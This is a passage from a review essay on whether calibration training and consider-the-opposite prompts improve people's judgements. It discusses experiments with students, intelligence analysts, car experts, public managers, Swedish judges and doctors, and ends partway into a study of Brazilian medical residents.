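A sensitivity of 1 means that a person's confidence rises by exactly as much as their accuracy. The trained group's confidence rose by only 0.30 points for each point of accuracy, no better than the untrained group's 0.37. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff estimated that untrained people would be neither overconfident nor underconfident on a test where they got about 78% right, compared with 63% for trained people. Training seems to have changed the level of difficulty at which people are well calibrated without making them better at noticing how difficult a question is. The trained group may have done well partly because the test was about as hard as the ones they had practised on.

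All eight researchers were underconfident, apparently because they knew about overconfidence and were determined to avoid it. They were also the most sensitive to difficulty, which suggests that people can learn to notice how hard a question is, though the two authors admitted they did not know how they did it. The groups were small, the comparison was not randomised, and only the trained people and the researchers were told to be as well calibrated as possible.

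### Different lessons for calibration and resolution

Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (1992), compared several kinds of feedback on forecasts of American football games. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions and received feedback before the last three. Feedback about calibration improved their calibration, mainly by reducing overconfidence, but had no effect on their resolution, which is their ability to distinguish winners from losers. A separate group received feedback about resolution and did not improve on any measure. This is unsurprising, because forecasters can learn from a low score that their resolution is poor, but not what to look for.

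Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, compared feedback on calibration with teaching about the subject. They showed 84 students who knew little about art 100 slides of artworks and asked how likely each was to come from the later of two periods. Half the slides were easy and half were hard, based on an earlier group's results. Two groups of students then had 45 minutes of training. One received a graph of their own calibration, a few minutes of personal advice and a warning against extreme probabilities. The other heard a lecture on art history, with a handout listing the features of each period. A control group did an unrelated task. Everyone then judged another 100 slides. The Brier scores and resolution figures below are twice those in the paper, to match the scale from 0 to 2.

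| Slides and training | Overconfidence, before and after | Resolution, before and after | Brier score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, performance feedback | 18.8 → 10.6 points | 0.10 → 0.08 | 0.59 → 0.52 |
| Hard, art lecture | 17.6 → 18.4 points | 0.11 → 0.18 | 0.57 → 0.47 |
| Hard, no training | 18.8 → 16.8 points | 0.11 → 0.11 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| Easy, performance feedback | 4.2 → −2.2 points | 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.37 → 0.35 |
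| Easy, art lecture | 4.1 → 11.2 points | 0.22 → 0.28 | 0.35 → 0.30 |
| Easy, no training | 4.9 → 2.3 points | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.31 |

Performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve resolution. The lecture raised students' accuracy on hard slides from 57% to 71%, but their confidence rose at least as much. On easy slides, the lecture made them much more overconfident. Stone and Opel suggest that students overestimated how much they had learned because the handout presented its rules as if they were absolute. They conclude that calibration and resolution are separate skills and that people need training in both.

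Students who had received performance feedback mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70%, avoiding extreme judgements as the trainer had advised, while the other groups most often answered 0% or 100%. At any given probability, however, the feedback group's answers were only slightly better calibrated than the others'. Their caution left them slightly underconfident on easy slides. On hard slides they scored 0.52, worse than the 0.50 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Only the students who had learned some art history did better than 0.50.

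The effect of the feedback is also less certain than the before-and-after figures suggest. The reduction in overconfidence relative to the control group was only just significant on the hard slides (p = 0.05) and not significant on the easy ones (p = 0.21). The lecture's effect on resolution was clear on the hard slides (p < 0.001), but on the easy ones the control group improved nearly as much.

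Two other experiments fit this pattern less well. In one, from 1988, performance feedback improved resolution but not calibration. Stone and Opel think this was an artefact, because participants could skip questions, which left few answers to analyse, and because using more distinct probabilities raises the resolution score even if the person knows no more than before. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices* (1995), calibration improved with every kind of feedback, including simple outcome feedback. Forecasting skill also improved, but only among people who received performance feedback or saw the outcomes in the same format as their forecasts. Seeing outcomes in that format may have taught people about how prices move as well as about their own forecasting.

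### When lower confidence leads to better judgements

An evaluator who becomes less confident may seek help. Sieck and Arkes (2005) tested this in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*. Participants played a new lawyer who had to predict whether potential jurors thought that a terminally ill patient should be allowed to end their own life. The jurors were real respondents to an American survey, and participants saw their age, political party, drinking, religious attendance and view of premarital sex. Most participants could also click a button to see the prediction of a statistical equation, which was right about 74% of the time on new cases.

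In the first experiment, 114 students judged 120 jurors, and half of the students learned each juror's real opinion after giving their answer. All of them then judged 60 more without feedback. Outcome feedback made no difference, and every group was overconfident by 11 to 15 points. Students who could use the equation looked at it for only 30 to 43% of the jurors, depending on the group. They thought afterwards that they had been right about half the time or more when they disagreed with it, but they had been right about a quarter of the time.

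In the second experiment, with 148 paid participants, some saw a bar chart comparing their average confidence with their share of right answers, and a separate chart for the cases where they had disagreed with the equation. They had to say whether each chart showed overconfidence, underconfidence or good calibration. This feedback didn't reduce their overconfidence either. Sieck and Arkes suspected that people had forgotten the charts, or had decided that the first set of jurors was unusually difficult.

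The third experiment made the feedback harder to ignore. After judging 60 jurors, students looked at a chart and then had to enter from memory their average confidence, their share of right answers, and the direction and size of the correction they needed. The program would not continue or make the equation available until every entry was correct.

| Third experiment (75 students) | No feedback | Enhanced feedback |
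|---|---|---|
| Looked at the equation | 48% of jurors | 68% of jurors |
| Agreed with the equation | 78% | 87% |
| Average confidence | 74% | 74% |
| Share right | 64% | 68% |
| Overconfidence | 10 points | 6 points |

Confidence was the same in both groups, so the reduction in overconfidence came entirely from better answers. In a separate check without the equation, the same feedback had lowered average confidence from 75% to 71% and left accuracy about the same, although the evidence for the drop was weak (p = 0.039 on a one-sided test). Students probably trusted their own intuition less, consulted the equation more, and then adopted its answers and some of its confidence. They did not get better at sensing which of their own answers were right, since the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.19 with the feedback and 0.21 without it.

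The best argument for lowering confidence, even if self-monitoring doesn't improve, is that a referee who doubts her first verdict may rerun an analysis or ask a statistician and reach a better one. This benefit depends on having a better source and using it. The students would have been right more often if they had always followed the equation, and those who had received the enhanced feedback still overrated themselves by 34 points on the cases where they overruled it.

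### Why weather forecasters and bridge players do well

The Behavioural Insights Team's *Stay calibrated* (2025) cites the two standard examples, weather forecasters and experienced bridge players, as evidence that good calibration is possible. Both groups repeatedly judge the same kind of event and soon learn the result. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain knows by the next day whether it rained. A bridge player commits to winning a certain number of tricks, called the contract, and finds out within minutes whether they succeeded. Keren's 1987 study, which Sieck and Arkes describe, found that expert bridge players were extremely well calibrated about their chances of making their contracts, while less experienced players were overconfident.

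Outcome feedback did not help the students who judged 120 jurors, so prompt feedback alone cannot explain why forecasters and expert players are well calibrated. Both groups have also had years of practice. Forecasters state their probabilities as numbers, which can be checked, and Stone and Opel note that meteorology teaches calibration directly, while medicine and clinical psychology mostly teach the subject matter and leave trainees to work out how sure to be. Selection may also matter. Keren compared experts with weaker players rather than following the same people over time, which leaves open the possibility that players with good judgement are more likely to become experts.

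Weather forecasting and bridge also supply many results that are at least partly independent. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed why this matters. Suppose an evaluator must judge ten findings from one laboratory, all of which depend on the same instrument. She believes that all ten are true if the instrument works and false if it doesn't, and she thinks there is a 70% chance that it works. She should therefore give each finding a 70% chance of being true, but the share that turn out true will be either 100% or zero. Her calibration on this set will look poor even if 70% was the right estimate, and feedback based on it would push her towards a worse estimate.

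Kadane and Lichtenstein proved that, without feedback on outcomes, people can expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. They did not think this explained away the overconfidence that studies usually find. But they concluded that training people to be calibrated "may be misplaced", even though Lichtenstein had run the best-known training experiments two years earlier.

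### Seventy intelligence analysts take the course

Kelly and Mandel tested the Hubbard course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, after an intelligence organisation that had used it asked whether it worked. The analysts had an average of five years' experience, and most had a master's degree. They answered one set of questions about a week before the course and another set after it, usually within a few days. Each set had 20 true/false questions and 20 that called for interval estimates at 90% confidence. All the questions were about the populations of large cities, such as whether New York had more people than Tokyo in 2020 (true/false) or how many people lived in Toronto (interval). Kelly and Mandel used results from an earlier group to match the two sets of questions for difficulty or familiarity.

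They measured overconfidence, which they call bias, and miscalibration, which is the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in either direction. Miscalibration on the intervals fell sharply (d = 1.05, meaning the average improvement was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the individual changes). The paper's text does not give each task's averages before and after training. A rough reconstruction from its test statistics suggests that the 90% intervals contained the true value just under 40% of the time before the course and almost 75% of the time after it, which is still well short of 90%.

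On the true/false questions, the analysts were already underconfident, and the course made them more so (d = 0.37, p = 0.003). By the same reconstruction, their underconfidence grew from about 10 points to about 14. Their accuracy also fell slightly, from 80% to 76%, so their average confidence must have fallen by about 8 points. Miscalibration also increased, but not significantly (p = 0.076).

Kelly and Mandel infer that the course lowered analysts' confidence without making them better judges of their own knowledge. Better judges should have widened their intervals and raised their confidence on the true/false questions. Instead, the course improved calibration where analysts had been overconfident and worsened it where they had been underconfident. If this inference is right, the course would make a perfectly calibrated evaluator underconfident. If the study had used only one type of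 question, the course would have looked either highly effective or harmful.

The content of the course fits this explanation. Trainees are told that they will probably be overconfident, especially at first. The course's tables include two degrees of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence, and in the premortem trainees consider why they might be wrong but never why they might be right. This emphasis on overconfidence is a particular problem for intelligence analysts. Kelly and Mandel cite an analysis of more than 2,000 real intelligence forecasts that found them underconfident, and excessive caution makes a forecast less useful to its recipients.

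Their second argument is weaker. Kelly and Mandel take it as further evidence against better self-monitoring that people who improved more on one task did not improve more on the other (r = −0.06). But a general drop in confidence should also have affected both tasks, so analysts whose confidence fell more on one would tend to show a larger fall on the other. Yet changes in bias were uncorrelated too (r = −0.10). With only 20 questions per test, individual changes are noisy and any real correlation would be hard to detect. Or perhaps the analysts learned two separate habits, to widen their ranges and to lower their percentages.

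The study had no control group, and Kelly and Mandel did not register their analyses in advance. The lack of a control group hardly matters for the intervals, because untrained students in Stone and Opel's experiment became only two or three points less overconfident by their second test, far less than the change here. But the change on the true/false questions, on which the main inference rests, was small enough for a control group to have made a difference. The analysts also found these questions easier than the earlier group had, with 80% right before training against 69%, and people tend to be underconfident on easy questions. With harder questions, the study might have found that the course helped on both tasks.

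The study also did not measure resolution. Its measures compare average confidence with average accuracy, so they could not show whether an analyst had learned to be surer of her right answers and less sure of her wrong ones. The inference is still likely to be correct because it agrees with the older experiments. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees were no more sensitive to difficulty than untrained people, and Stone and Opel's students mostly stopped using extreme probabilities.

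Promoters of the training are more optimistic. The Behavioural Insights Team says calibration is trainable and compares it to physical fitness, which people build through habit and repetition. Hubbard Decision Research shows trainees the course's effects on earlier groups and encourages them to use the method on real estimates at work. Kelly and Mandel's interval results support such claims. But a company that judges its success by tests within the course can't easily tell whether trainees' judgement has improved or they have just become more cautious.

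The course's own standards are unreliable tests of calibration. The course tells trainees that they are probably overconfident if fewer than 14 of their 20 intervals contain the right answer, although a calibrated person should average 18. Someone whose 90% intervals contain the right answer only 70% of the time would reach 14 about three times in five, and anyone can reach 20 by giving extremely wide ranges. On the true/false questions, trainees count as not yet calibrated if their expected and actual scores differ by more than 2 points. A perfectly calibrated person who is 75% sure of every answer would fail that test about one time in five, while someone equally sure but right only 65% of the time would pass it nearly three times in five.

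## When does considering the opposite correct a judgement, and when does it fail?

The premortem in the Hubbard course is one form of consider-the-opposite, a method in which people think of reasons why their first judgement may be wrong. It takes a few minutes and needs no record of past judgements, so even a referee who never learns which papers were right can use it. It might also lead the evaluator to a better verdict and not just a less confident one, because a good reason against a verdict is evidence about the case itself. Feedback on calibration mostly fails to improve verdicts in this way.

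### Searching memory for support

The method rests on a theory about where confidence comes from. Someone who faces a question usually forms a tentative answer early, then searches their memory and recalls mostly evidence that fits it. Evidence against the answer comes to mind less easily, or they explain it away. They then judge how sure they are from a one-sided sample of the evidence.

Suppose a referee's first impression is that a drug trial is sound. She remembers that an earlier trial had a similar result and that the research group is careful. She has just read that the patients who dropped out were mostly the sickest, but she doesn't think of this when judging the trial. Asking her what is wrong with the trial should bring this contrary evidence to mind.

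*Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested this theory with two-choice general-knowledge questions. In the first experiment, people listed reasons for and against each answer before choosing one and saying how confident they were. Their confidence then matched their accuracy much better. In the second, people chose an answer first and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, but writing a reason for it made no difference, presumably because people had already thought of some. *Known Unknowns*, by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, cites figures from the 1980 paper in which the share of right answers also rose, from 62.9% to 69.7%.

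The effect has been hard to repeat. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1982), in *Subjective confidence in forecasts*, asked people for reasons against their predictions of future events and found no improvement in calibration. Perhaps forecasts are harder to correct this way because people have to imagine the contrary evidence rather than recall it.

Walters and colleagues tested the prompt again in two experiments. In one, 254 people answered eight four-choice questions. In the other, 250 people answered ten two-choice questions without a prompt and then ten more with one. Some participants wrote down two reasons in favour of an answer they had rejected. Others tried a new method, writing down two things they did not know that would have helped them decide.

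| Questions and prompt | Confidence | Share right | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four answers, no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Four answers, reasons for another answer | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
| Four answers, unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Two answers, reasons for the other answer (before and after) | 68.0% → 66.0% | 63.5% → 62.6% | 4.5 → 3.4 points |
| Two answers, unknowns (before and after) | 67.8% → 62.8% | 62.3% → 62.0% | 5.5 → 0.8 points |

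On the four-answer questions, the classic prompt improved accuracy (p = 0.01) without changing confidence, probably because some people found a better case for another option and switched. On the two-answer questions, it lowered confidence slightly and did not improve accuracy. Accuracy may have improved only on the four-answer questions because people's first choices were wrong more often there, about 62% of the time compared with 37%, so there were more errors to correct.

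Listing unknowns lowered confidence more than the classic prompt did, and Walters and colleagues consider it the more effective method. But the two methods did not differ significantly in overconfidence, which is what matters, in either experiment. Walters and colleagues also report that listing unknowns reduced confidence only where it was too high. On topics where people were overconfident, their overconfidence fell from 15.3 to 6.8 points, while on the other topics they went from 2.6 to 3.9 points underconfident. This would be an advantage over the Hubbard course, which made underconfident analysts more underconfident. However, the evidence that the effect differed between the two sets of topics was marginal (p = 0.063).

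Another of their results casts some doubt on the memory-search theory. They asked 134 students to write down their reasons for being more or less confident in three of their answers. The reasons favoured the chosen answer, as the theory predicts, but students whose reasons were more one-sided were not more overconfident. Students who mentioned more things they didn't know were less overconfident. With only three questions per student, the study could easily have missed a real link between one-sidedness and overconfidence. Still, people may be overconfident partly because they overlook gaps in the evidence, which is different from overlooking evidence for the other side.

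### Why "be fair" is not enough

The best-known experiment on considering the opposite concerns bias in how people judge research. In 1979, Lord, Ross and Lepper had supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deterred murder and the other finding that it did not. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was better done and more convincing, and came away more committed to its original view.

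Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, repeated this experiment with two extra groups. They told one group to be as objective and unbiased as possible, like a judge or juror. They told the other to ask at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. The group told to be unbiased was as biased as people given no special instruction, but the group that imagined the opposite result showed no bias.

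People who are told to be fair mostly think they already are, and the instruction doesn't help them notice when they aren't. Imagining the opposite result gives them a way to check. A supporter of the death penalty who dismisses a study because it compared only neighbouring states can ask whether she would have objected to the comparison if the study had found fewer murders in the states with executions. A referee can ask the same about a sample size or a choice of control group. This version of the method also relies less on memory, because the evaluator applies the same standard twice instead of having to come up with a new objection.

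The experiment measured even-handedness, not accuracy. The researchers made up both studies, so no rating of them could be right or wrong. If one of two studies is better, a good evaluator should rate it higher whichever side it favours.

Trying to be accurate also fails to reduce anchoring, in which a number someone has just considered pulls their own estimate towards it. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) describes earlier experiments in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor a warning about the direction of the bias reduced it. Motivation can sometimes help with other biases, though. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) cites an experiment by Schuette and Fazio in which people who expected to have their judgements compared with those of experts, and to justify them to other participants, did not favour the research that agreed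 with them. Perhaps expecting to defend a judgement makes people look for objections without a prompt.

### A push in one direction

Mussweiler and Strack tested the method on 60 German car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. The experimenter drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett. He told half of the experts that he thought it should sell for about 2,800 marks, and the other half about 5,000 marks, then asked whether that was too high or too low. He asked half of the experts for reasons against the suggested price before asking them what they thought the car was worth. The others gave their estimates without this step.

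When the experts weren't asked that question, they valued the car at an average of 2,520 marks after hearing the low price and 3,563 after hearing the high one, a gap of 1,043 marks. When they were asked it, the averages were 2,783 and 3,130, a gap of 347. The proposed explanation is close to the memory-search theory. To decide whether a car is worth 5,000 marks, an expert first considers whether it could be, which brings to mind whatever makes it valuable. He still has those facts in mind when he makes his own estimate, unless someone asks him to think of others.

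A weakness of the experiment is that the experimenter introduced the request by saying that a friend thought the price was too high (or too low). The experts therefore heard a second opinion, which alone could have changed their estimates. Among those who heard the high price, experts who gave more arguments against it made lower estimates. This suggests that the arguments mattered, but the correlation was weak and came from very few people (r = −0.39, p < 0.07 on a one-sided test).

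In a second experiment, 31 students estimated the chances of two political events, one of which was Chancellor Kohl's re-election, after considering a figure of 20% or 80% that they believed was random. Before estimating, some listed three arguments that the event would happen, some listed three that it would not, and some listed none. The arguments moved estimates in the direction they supported, whichever figure the students had considered. Students who had considered 80% and then argued that the event would happen gave even higher estimates.

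Listing reasons pushes a judgement in one direction, so it helps only if the judgement was off in the other direction. Mussweiler and Strack acknowledge that people who correct for a bias they don't have may make an accurate estimate worse. For an underconfident evaluator, the useful "opposite" is a list of reasons why she may be right.

Considering alternatives can also leave a person's original mistaken belief in place. Hirt and Markman gave 307 students information about a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, including test answers that showed no link between a taste for risk and success in the job. Students who then wrote an explanation of why risk-takers would make better firefighters estimated the correlation at 0.65, and those who explained the reverse estimated it at −0.17. Students who explained two different possibilities gave estimates of about 0.3, the same as students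 who had explained nothing, even though the material didn't support any link. The second explanation had only undone the effect of the first. Many debiasing experiments count this as success, but an evaluator needs the right answer, and her original judgement may also be wrong.

### The alternative has to be believable

Hirt and Markman also found that the alternative does not have to be the exact opposite. In another experiment, 548 students read about two school football teams and explained a hypothetical result, such as a convincing win for one of them. This made them think that team was more likely to win. The effect disappeared when students also explained a win for the other team, or a narrow win for the same team. Students who explained two wins for the same team still remembered a larger share of facts in its favour than students who had explained nothing, but their predictions were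 no longer biased towards it.

This is evidence against the simplest form of the memory-search theory, in which people become less biased because they remember a more balanced set of facts. Hirt and Markman think that people who give a second explanation realize the result is less predictable than it seemed, and then start to imagine further possibilities.

Their third experiment tested this on 115 baseball fans during the 1993 season. The fans read about the seven teams in one division and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. Most of them first explained how Montreal might win, and some then explained how another team might.

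| Explanations written | Average chance given to Montreal |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Montreal only | 69% |
| Montreal, then St Louis | 45% |
| Montreal, then Chicago | 51% |
| Montreal, then a team of the fan's choice | 45% |
| Montreal, then Florida | 64% |

Florida was a new team that nobody expected to do well, and explaining how it could win had no significant effect. The less plausible a fan found the alternative team, the higher the chance they gave Montreal (r = 0.43). Explaining a win for St Louis or Chicago, which were plausible alternatives, got fans thinking about all the teams. These fans ranked Philadelphia higher, although nobody had asked them about it, but did not raise their opinion of the team they had explained. Philadelphia was leading the division at the time and went on to win it.

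Asking people for too many alternatives can strengthen the bias it is meant to reduce. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more predictable than it was. They asked people to list either two or ten ways an event could have turned out differently. Those asked for ten saw the actual outcome as more inevitable than those asked for two. They had found the task difficult and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other outcomes were unlikely. Similarly, a referee who has to list ten objections to a paper may think of two good ones, struggle to find the rest, and become more confident in the paper.

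The car experts' results fit this pattern. Those who heard the low price, which was close to what they thought the car was worth, gave an average of 1.3 arguments against it, while those who heard the high price gave 2.7. Asking for these arguments moved the low-price group's estimates by 263 marks and the high-price group's by 433.

Implausible alternatives may also explain why Hu and Simmons found that people became more confident after assigning a probability to every possible outcome. Most participants gave more than half of the probability to the three ranges closest to their own prediction, and could see how little was left for the others. In two of the studies, where people predicted basketball scores, ticking the ranges that might contain the score had no significant effect on confidence, but assigning probabilities to the ranges raised people's stated chance of being within 5 points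 of the score by about 5 percentage points. In two other studies, asking for a second-best and a third-best guess also raised people's confidence ratings for their first guess.

Hu and Simmons then asked people why their confidence had changed. Most of those who had become more confident said that their prediction now seemed more likely or that the alternatives seemed implausible. Many of those who had become less confident said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't thought of before. The participants were online volunteers, and experts may already consider a wider range of outcomes. But the same exercise evidently has opposite effects on different people, depending on what they think of when they consider the alternatives.

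### Averaging two estimates

For numerical questions, an evaluator can average her first estimate with a contrary one, a method Herzog and Hertwig proposed in 2009 as "dialectical bootstrapping". She assumes her first estimate is wrong, thinks of reasons why, works out whether they suggest it is too high or too low, and then makes the second estimate.

Herzog and Hertwig's *Think Twice and Then* gives the example of someone who estimates that people have 100,000 hairs on their heads and, after reconsidering, 150,000, for an average of 125,000. If the true number is 120,000, the first estimate is 20,000 too low and the second 30,000 too high, but the average is only 5,000 too high. If the true number is 160,000, both estimates are too low, by 60,000 and 10,000. The average is then 35,000 too low, which is no better than she could expect from picking one estimate at random. If her second estimate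 had also been 100,000, averaging would have changed nothing.

With squared errors, which the Brier score also uses, the gain has an exact size:

squared error of the average = average of the two squared errors − (difference between the estimates)² / 4

In thousands of hairs, the last term is 50²/4 = 625. If the truth is 120, the squared error of the average is 650 − 625 = 25, and if the truth is 160, it is 1,850 − 625 = 1,225. The more the two estimates differ, the more averaging improves on a random choice between them. But a second estimate far from the truth also raises the average of the two squared errors. Averaging is more accurate than the first estimate alone only if the second estimate moves towards the truth and, if it overshoots, lands less than three times as far from the truth as the first.

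In practice the gain is small. Herzog and Hertwig asked 285 Swiss students 20 questions with percentage answers, such as the world literacy rate among people aged 15 or over. Second estimates typically differed from the first by 10.4 percentage points when students used the contrary method and by 6.7 when they just answered again. The true value lay between the two estimates on 22% of questions with the contrary method and 14% without it. Averaging the two estimates reduced the error by about 2% with the contrary method and not at all without it, although the uncertainty range for the difference just included zero. White and Antonakis had already disputed in 2013 whether the original experiment showed a benefit.

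The students' contrary estimates were on average slightly less accurate than their first ones, so doubting an estimate is not a good enough reason to replace it.

Thinking of objections before giving an answer worked better. Another group of students made an estimate in their heads, thought of reasons it could be wrong, and then entered a figure. Their average error was 17.0 points, compared with about 18.6 for everyone else's first estimates. This was about 8% lower, a reduction four times the gain from averaging.

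Other evidence about timing is conflicting. Some procedures for consulting experts ask for a lowest and a highest plausible value before the best estimate, partly to make people consider more possibilities. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, compared asking for the extremes first with asking for the best estimate first, in three experiments with a final sample of 550 people. They found a significant benefit from asking for the extremes first in only one of nine tests and advised scepticism. The order also made no difference to calibration. Intervals adjusted to 80% confidence contained the true value only 62 to 67% of the time.

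Mandel and colleagues' accuracy results are less negative than this suggests. People who gave the interval first had smaller errors in all nine comparisons. Average errors fell from 22.1 to 20.5 points in the first experiment, from 21.6 to 19.7 in the second and from 21.5 to 20.1 in the third. Roughly pooled, the gain is 1.7 points (standard error 0.5), which is unlikely to be chance. However, the team had excluded about 40% of the remaining participants in each of the first two experiments because too many of their answers were incomplete or inconsistent, which could have made the groups less comparable. Hu and Simmons found the reverse in a larger study of 1,816 people. Best estimates were slightly more accurate when they came before the interval or the list of probabilities (by 0.8 points, p = 0.047). Naming two extremes probably does little unless people also think about why the truth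 might lie near one of them.

### What the evaluator has to be able to find

The prompt works best when the evaluator can think of a good reason against her first judgement, which depends on what she knows. Walters and colleagues distinguish gaps in the evidence that a person would recognise if prompted from gaps that someone would have to teach them about. For example, the prompt will help an analyst who has forgotten to ask whether a country has enriched uranium, but only if she already knows that a nuclear weapon needs it.

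An evaluator should therefore look for the one or two strongest objections rather than try to fill a quota. She should do this while she is still willing to change her verdict, since some of the benefit comes from switching to a better answer. The prompt also helps more when questions are hard and first answers are often wrong than when the evaluator is usually right and already too cautious.

An evaluator who looks for objections to a paper and finds none can reasonably become more confident in it, but how much more depends on how well her search separates wrong papers from right ones. Suppose she thinks a paper is 70% likely to be right, and that a few minutes' thought would turn up a serious objection to 60% of wrong papers and 20% of right ones. Her probability should fall to 44% if she finds an objection and rise to 82% if she doesn't. If she is new to the field and would find an objection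 to only 30% of wrong papers and 25% of right ones, finding nothing should raise her probability only from 70% to 71%. The danger is that finding nothing feels much the same whether the paper is sound or she knows too little to see what is wrong with it.

Most participants in these experiments were students or online volunteers answering questions outside their own fields, so tests on professionals such as public managers and lawyers are more relevant to expert evaluators. An evaluator who can't think of a good objection may need to get one from a colleague or an AI system.

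## Do these methods work on professionals judging cases in their own field?

Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomised trials of debiasing training among students, with 10,941 participants. Medicine has dozens of studies, many on medical students, but government, law and intelligence have only a few each. Professionals might gain more than students from considering the opposite, because they know enough to find good objections, or they might gain less, if experience has already removed the errors the method corrects.

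### Public managers and anchoring

Nagtegaal, Tummers and colleagues (2020), in *Designing to Debias*, tested consider-the-opposite on 1,221 British public employees, about 31% of them managers. In one scenario, participants set the maximum number of days for answering a citizen's email. In the other, they rated an employee's performance from 0 to 100. Each scenario included a low or high number as an anchor, such as the employee's rating from the year before. Half of the participants answered straight away. The others first had to give two reasons why the low anchor was too low or the high anchor was too high. The researchers asked for two reasons because people they consulted found a third harder to think of.

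| Average answer | Low anchor | High anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days to reply, no prompt | 3.69 | 23.73 | 20.04 |
| Days to reply, two reasons | 5.20 | 19.00 | 13.80 |
| Performance rating, no prompt | 69.69 | 88.24 | 18.55 |
| Performance rating, two reasons | 71.73 | 81.56 | 9.83 |

Giving two reasons narrowed the gap by 31% for the email deadline and 47% for the performance rating. An earlier attempt to reduce anchoring among public servants by teaching them about it had failed. The car experts who argued against a suggested price narrowed their gap by two-thirds.

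Like the car experiment, this one revealed the direction of the error, a hint that an evaluator working alone would not have. The scenarios also had no right answers. A smaller gap is not always better, because last year's rating is some evidence of how good an employee is, and a sensible manager might give it some weight.

Managers and other employees responded differently. With the high anchor, for example, the prompt made other employees shorten the email deadline but had no significant effect on managers. Nagtegaal and colleagues suggest that managers may already have had a standard in mind, such as the 20 days that British law allows for freedom-of-information requests. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and the groups had too few people to detect small effects.

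### Swedish judges and a witness's past

For *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (2018), Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues wrote to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who are members of the public. Of these, 239 professional and 372 lay judges replied. They read about an assault trial in which one witness had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, and said how much this counted against his credibility. Before answering, some judges wrote down reasons why the conviction should and should not matter.

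| Weight given to the conviction | Professional, no prompt (143) | Professional, reasons (96) | Lay, no prompt (201) | Lay, reasons (171) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 79% | 63% | 61% |
| Some | 20% | 21% | 30% | 30% |
| Clear or strong | 5% | 0% | 7% | 8% |

Zenker and colleagues estimate an 87% probability that writing reasons made professional judges give the conviction less weight, which they call weak evidence. For lay judges, the probability was 38%. Three-quarters of the professionals gave the conviction no weight even without being asked to write reasons, so there was little left to reduce. Professional judges also justify decisions in writing as part of their job, so the exercise may have added little.

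Even the small effect on professionals is doubtful. The researchers left out anyone in the reasons group who wrote no reasons, and that group ended up a third smaller than the other. The judges who remained may have been unusually careful. The researchers also counted a lower weight as less bias, although lawyers could reasonably disagree about how relevant a conviction for arms trafficking is when assessing a witness.

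### Making doctors stop and check

In medicine, a cognitive forcing strategy makes a doctor stop and check for particular errors before settling on a diagnosis. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested one based on the word SLOW, whose letters stood for "sure?", "look, lacking, link", "opposite" and "worst-case scenario". Doctors and medical students diagnosed or answered questions about ten online cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. Half of them had to complete the SLOW checklist for each case before moving on. Those who used the checklist got an average of 2.8 cases right, compared with 3.1 for those who didn't (p = 0.49).

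About three-quarters of the 300 people who started the trial dropped out or gave unusable answers, leaving 37 in each group, less than half the number planned. Even so, a large benefit is unlikely, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.94 fewer right answers to 0.45 more. Separate interviews, in which 15 doctors and students thought aloud while using the checklist, gave a much more favourable impression. The participants liked the checklist, and O'Sullivan and Schofield judged that some who still had the wrong diagnosis made safer plans for the patient.

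Other trials of cognitive forcing have had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, mental health professionals who had learned about thinking errors and how to counter them made fewer mistakes in written cases about bipolar disorder in children. But training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors in computer-based cases.

Structured reflection takes longer, and *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the usual procedure. The doctor reads a case, gives a first diagnosis, and lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those she would expect but does not see. She then does the same for each alternative diagnosis before deciding. Two reviews ranked this among the most effective and consistent methods of improving diagnosis. But Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided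 Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, compared short and long versions of guided reflection with first impressions among 186 students, and neither version improved accuracy.

Reflection may also make judgments more accurate without improving calibration. In *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration*, students who reflected on skin conditions diagnosed them more accurately, but their confidence hardly changed and they were no better calibrated. Performance feedback usually improves calibration but not accuracy.

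### Teaching doctors to tell similar diseases apart

Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) argue in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* that attempts to improve doctors' reasoning have largely failed, and that doctors need better knowledge of diseases. Availability bias is the tendency to favour whatever comes to mind easily, such as a disease the doctor saw yesterday. Their experiment involved 91 second-year residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals.

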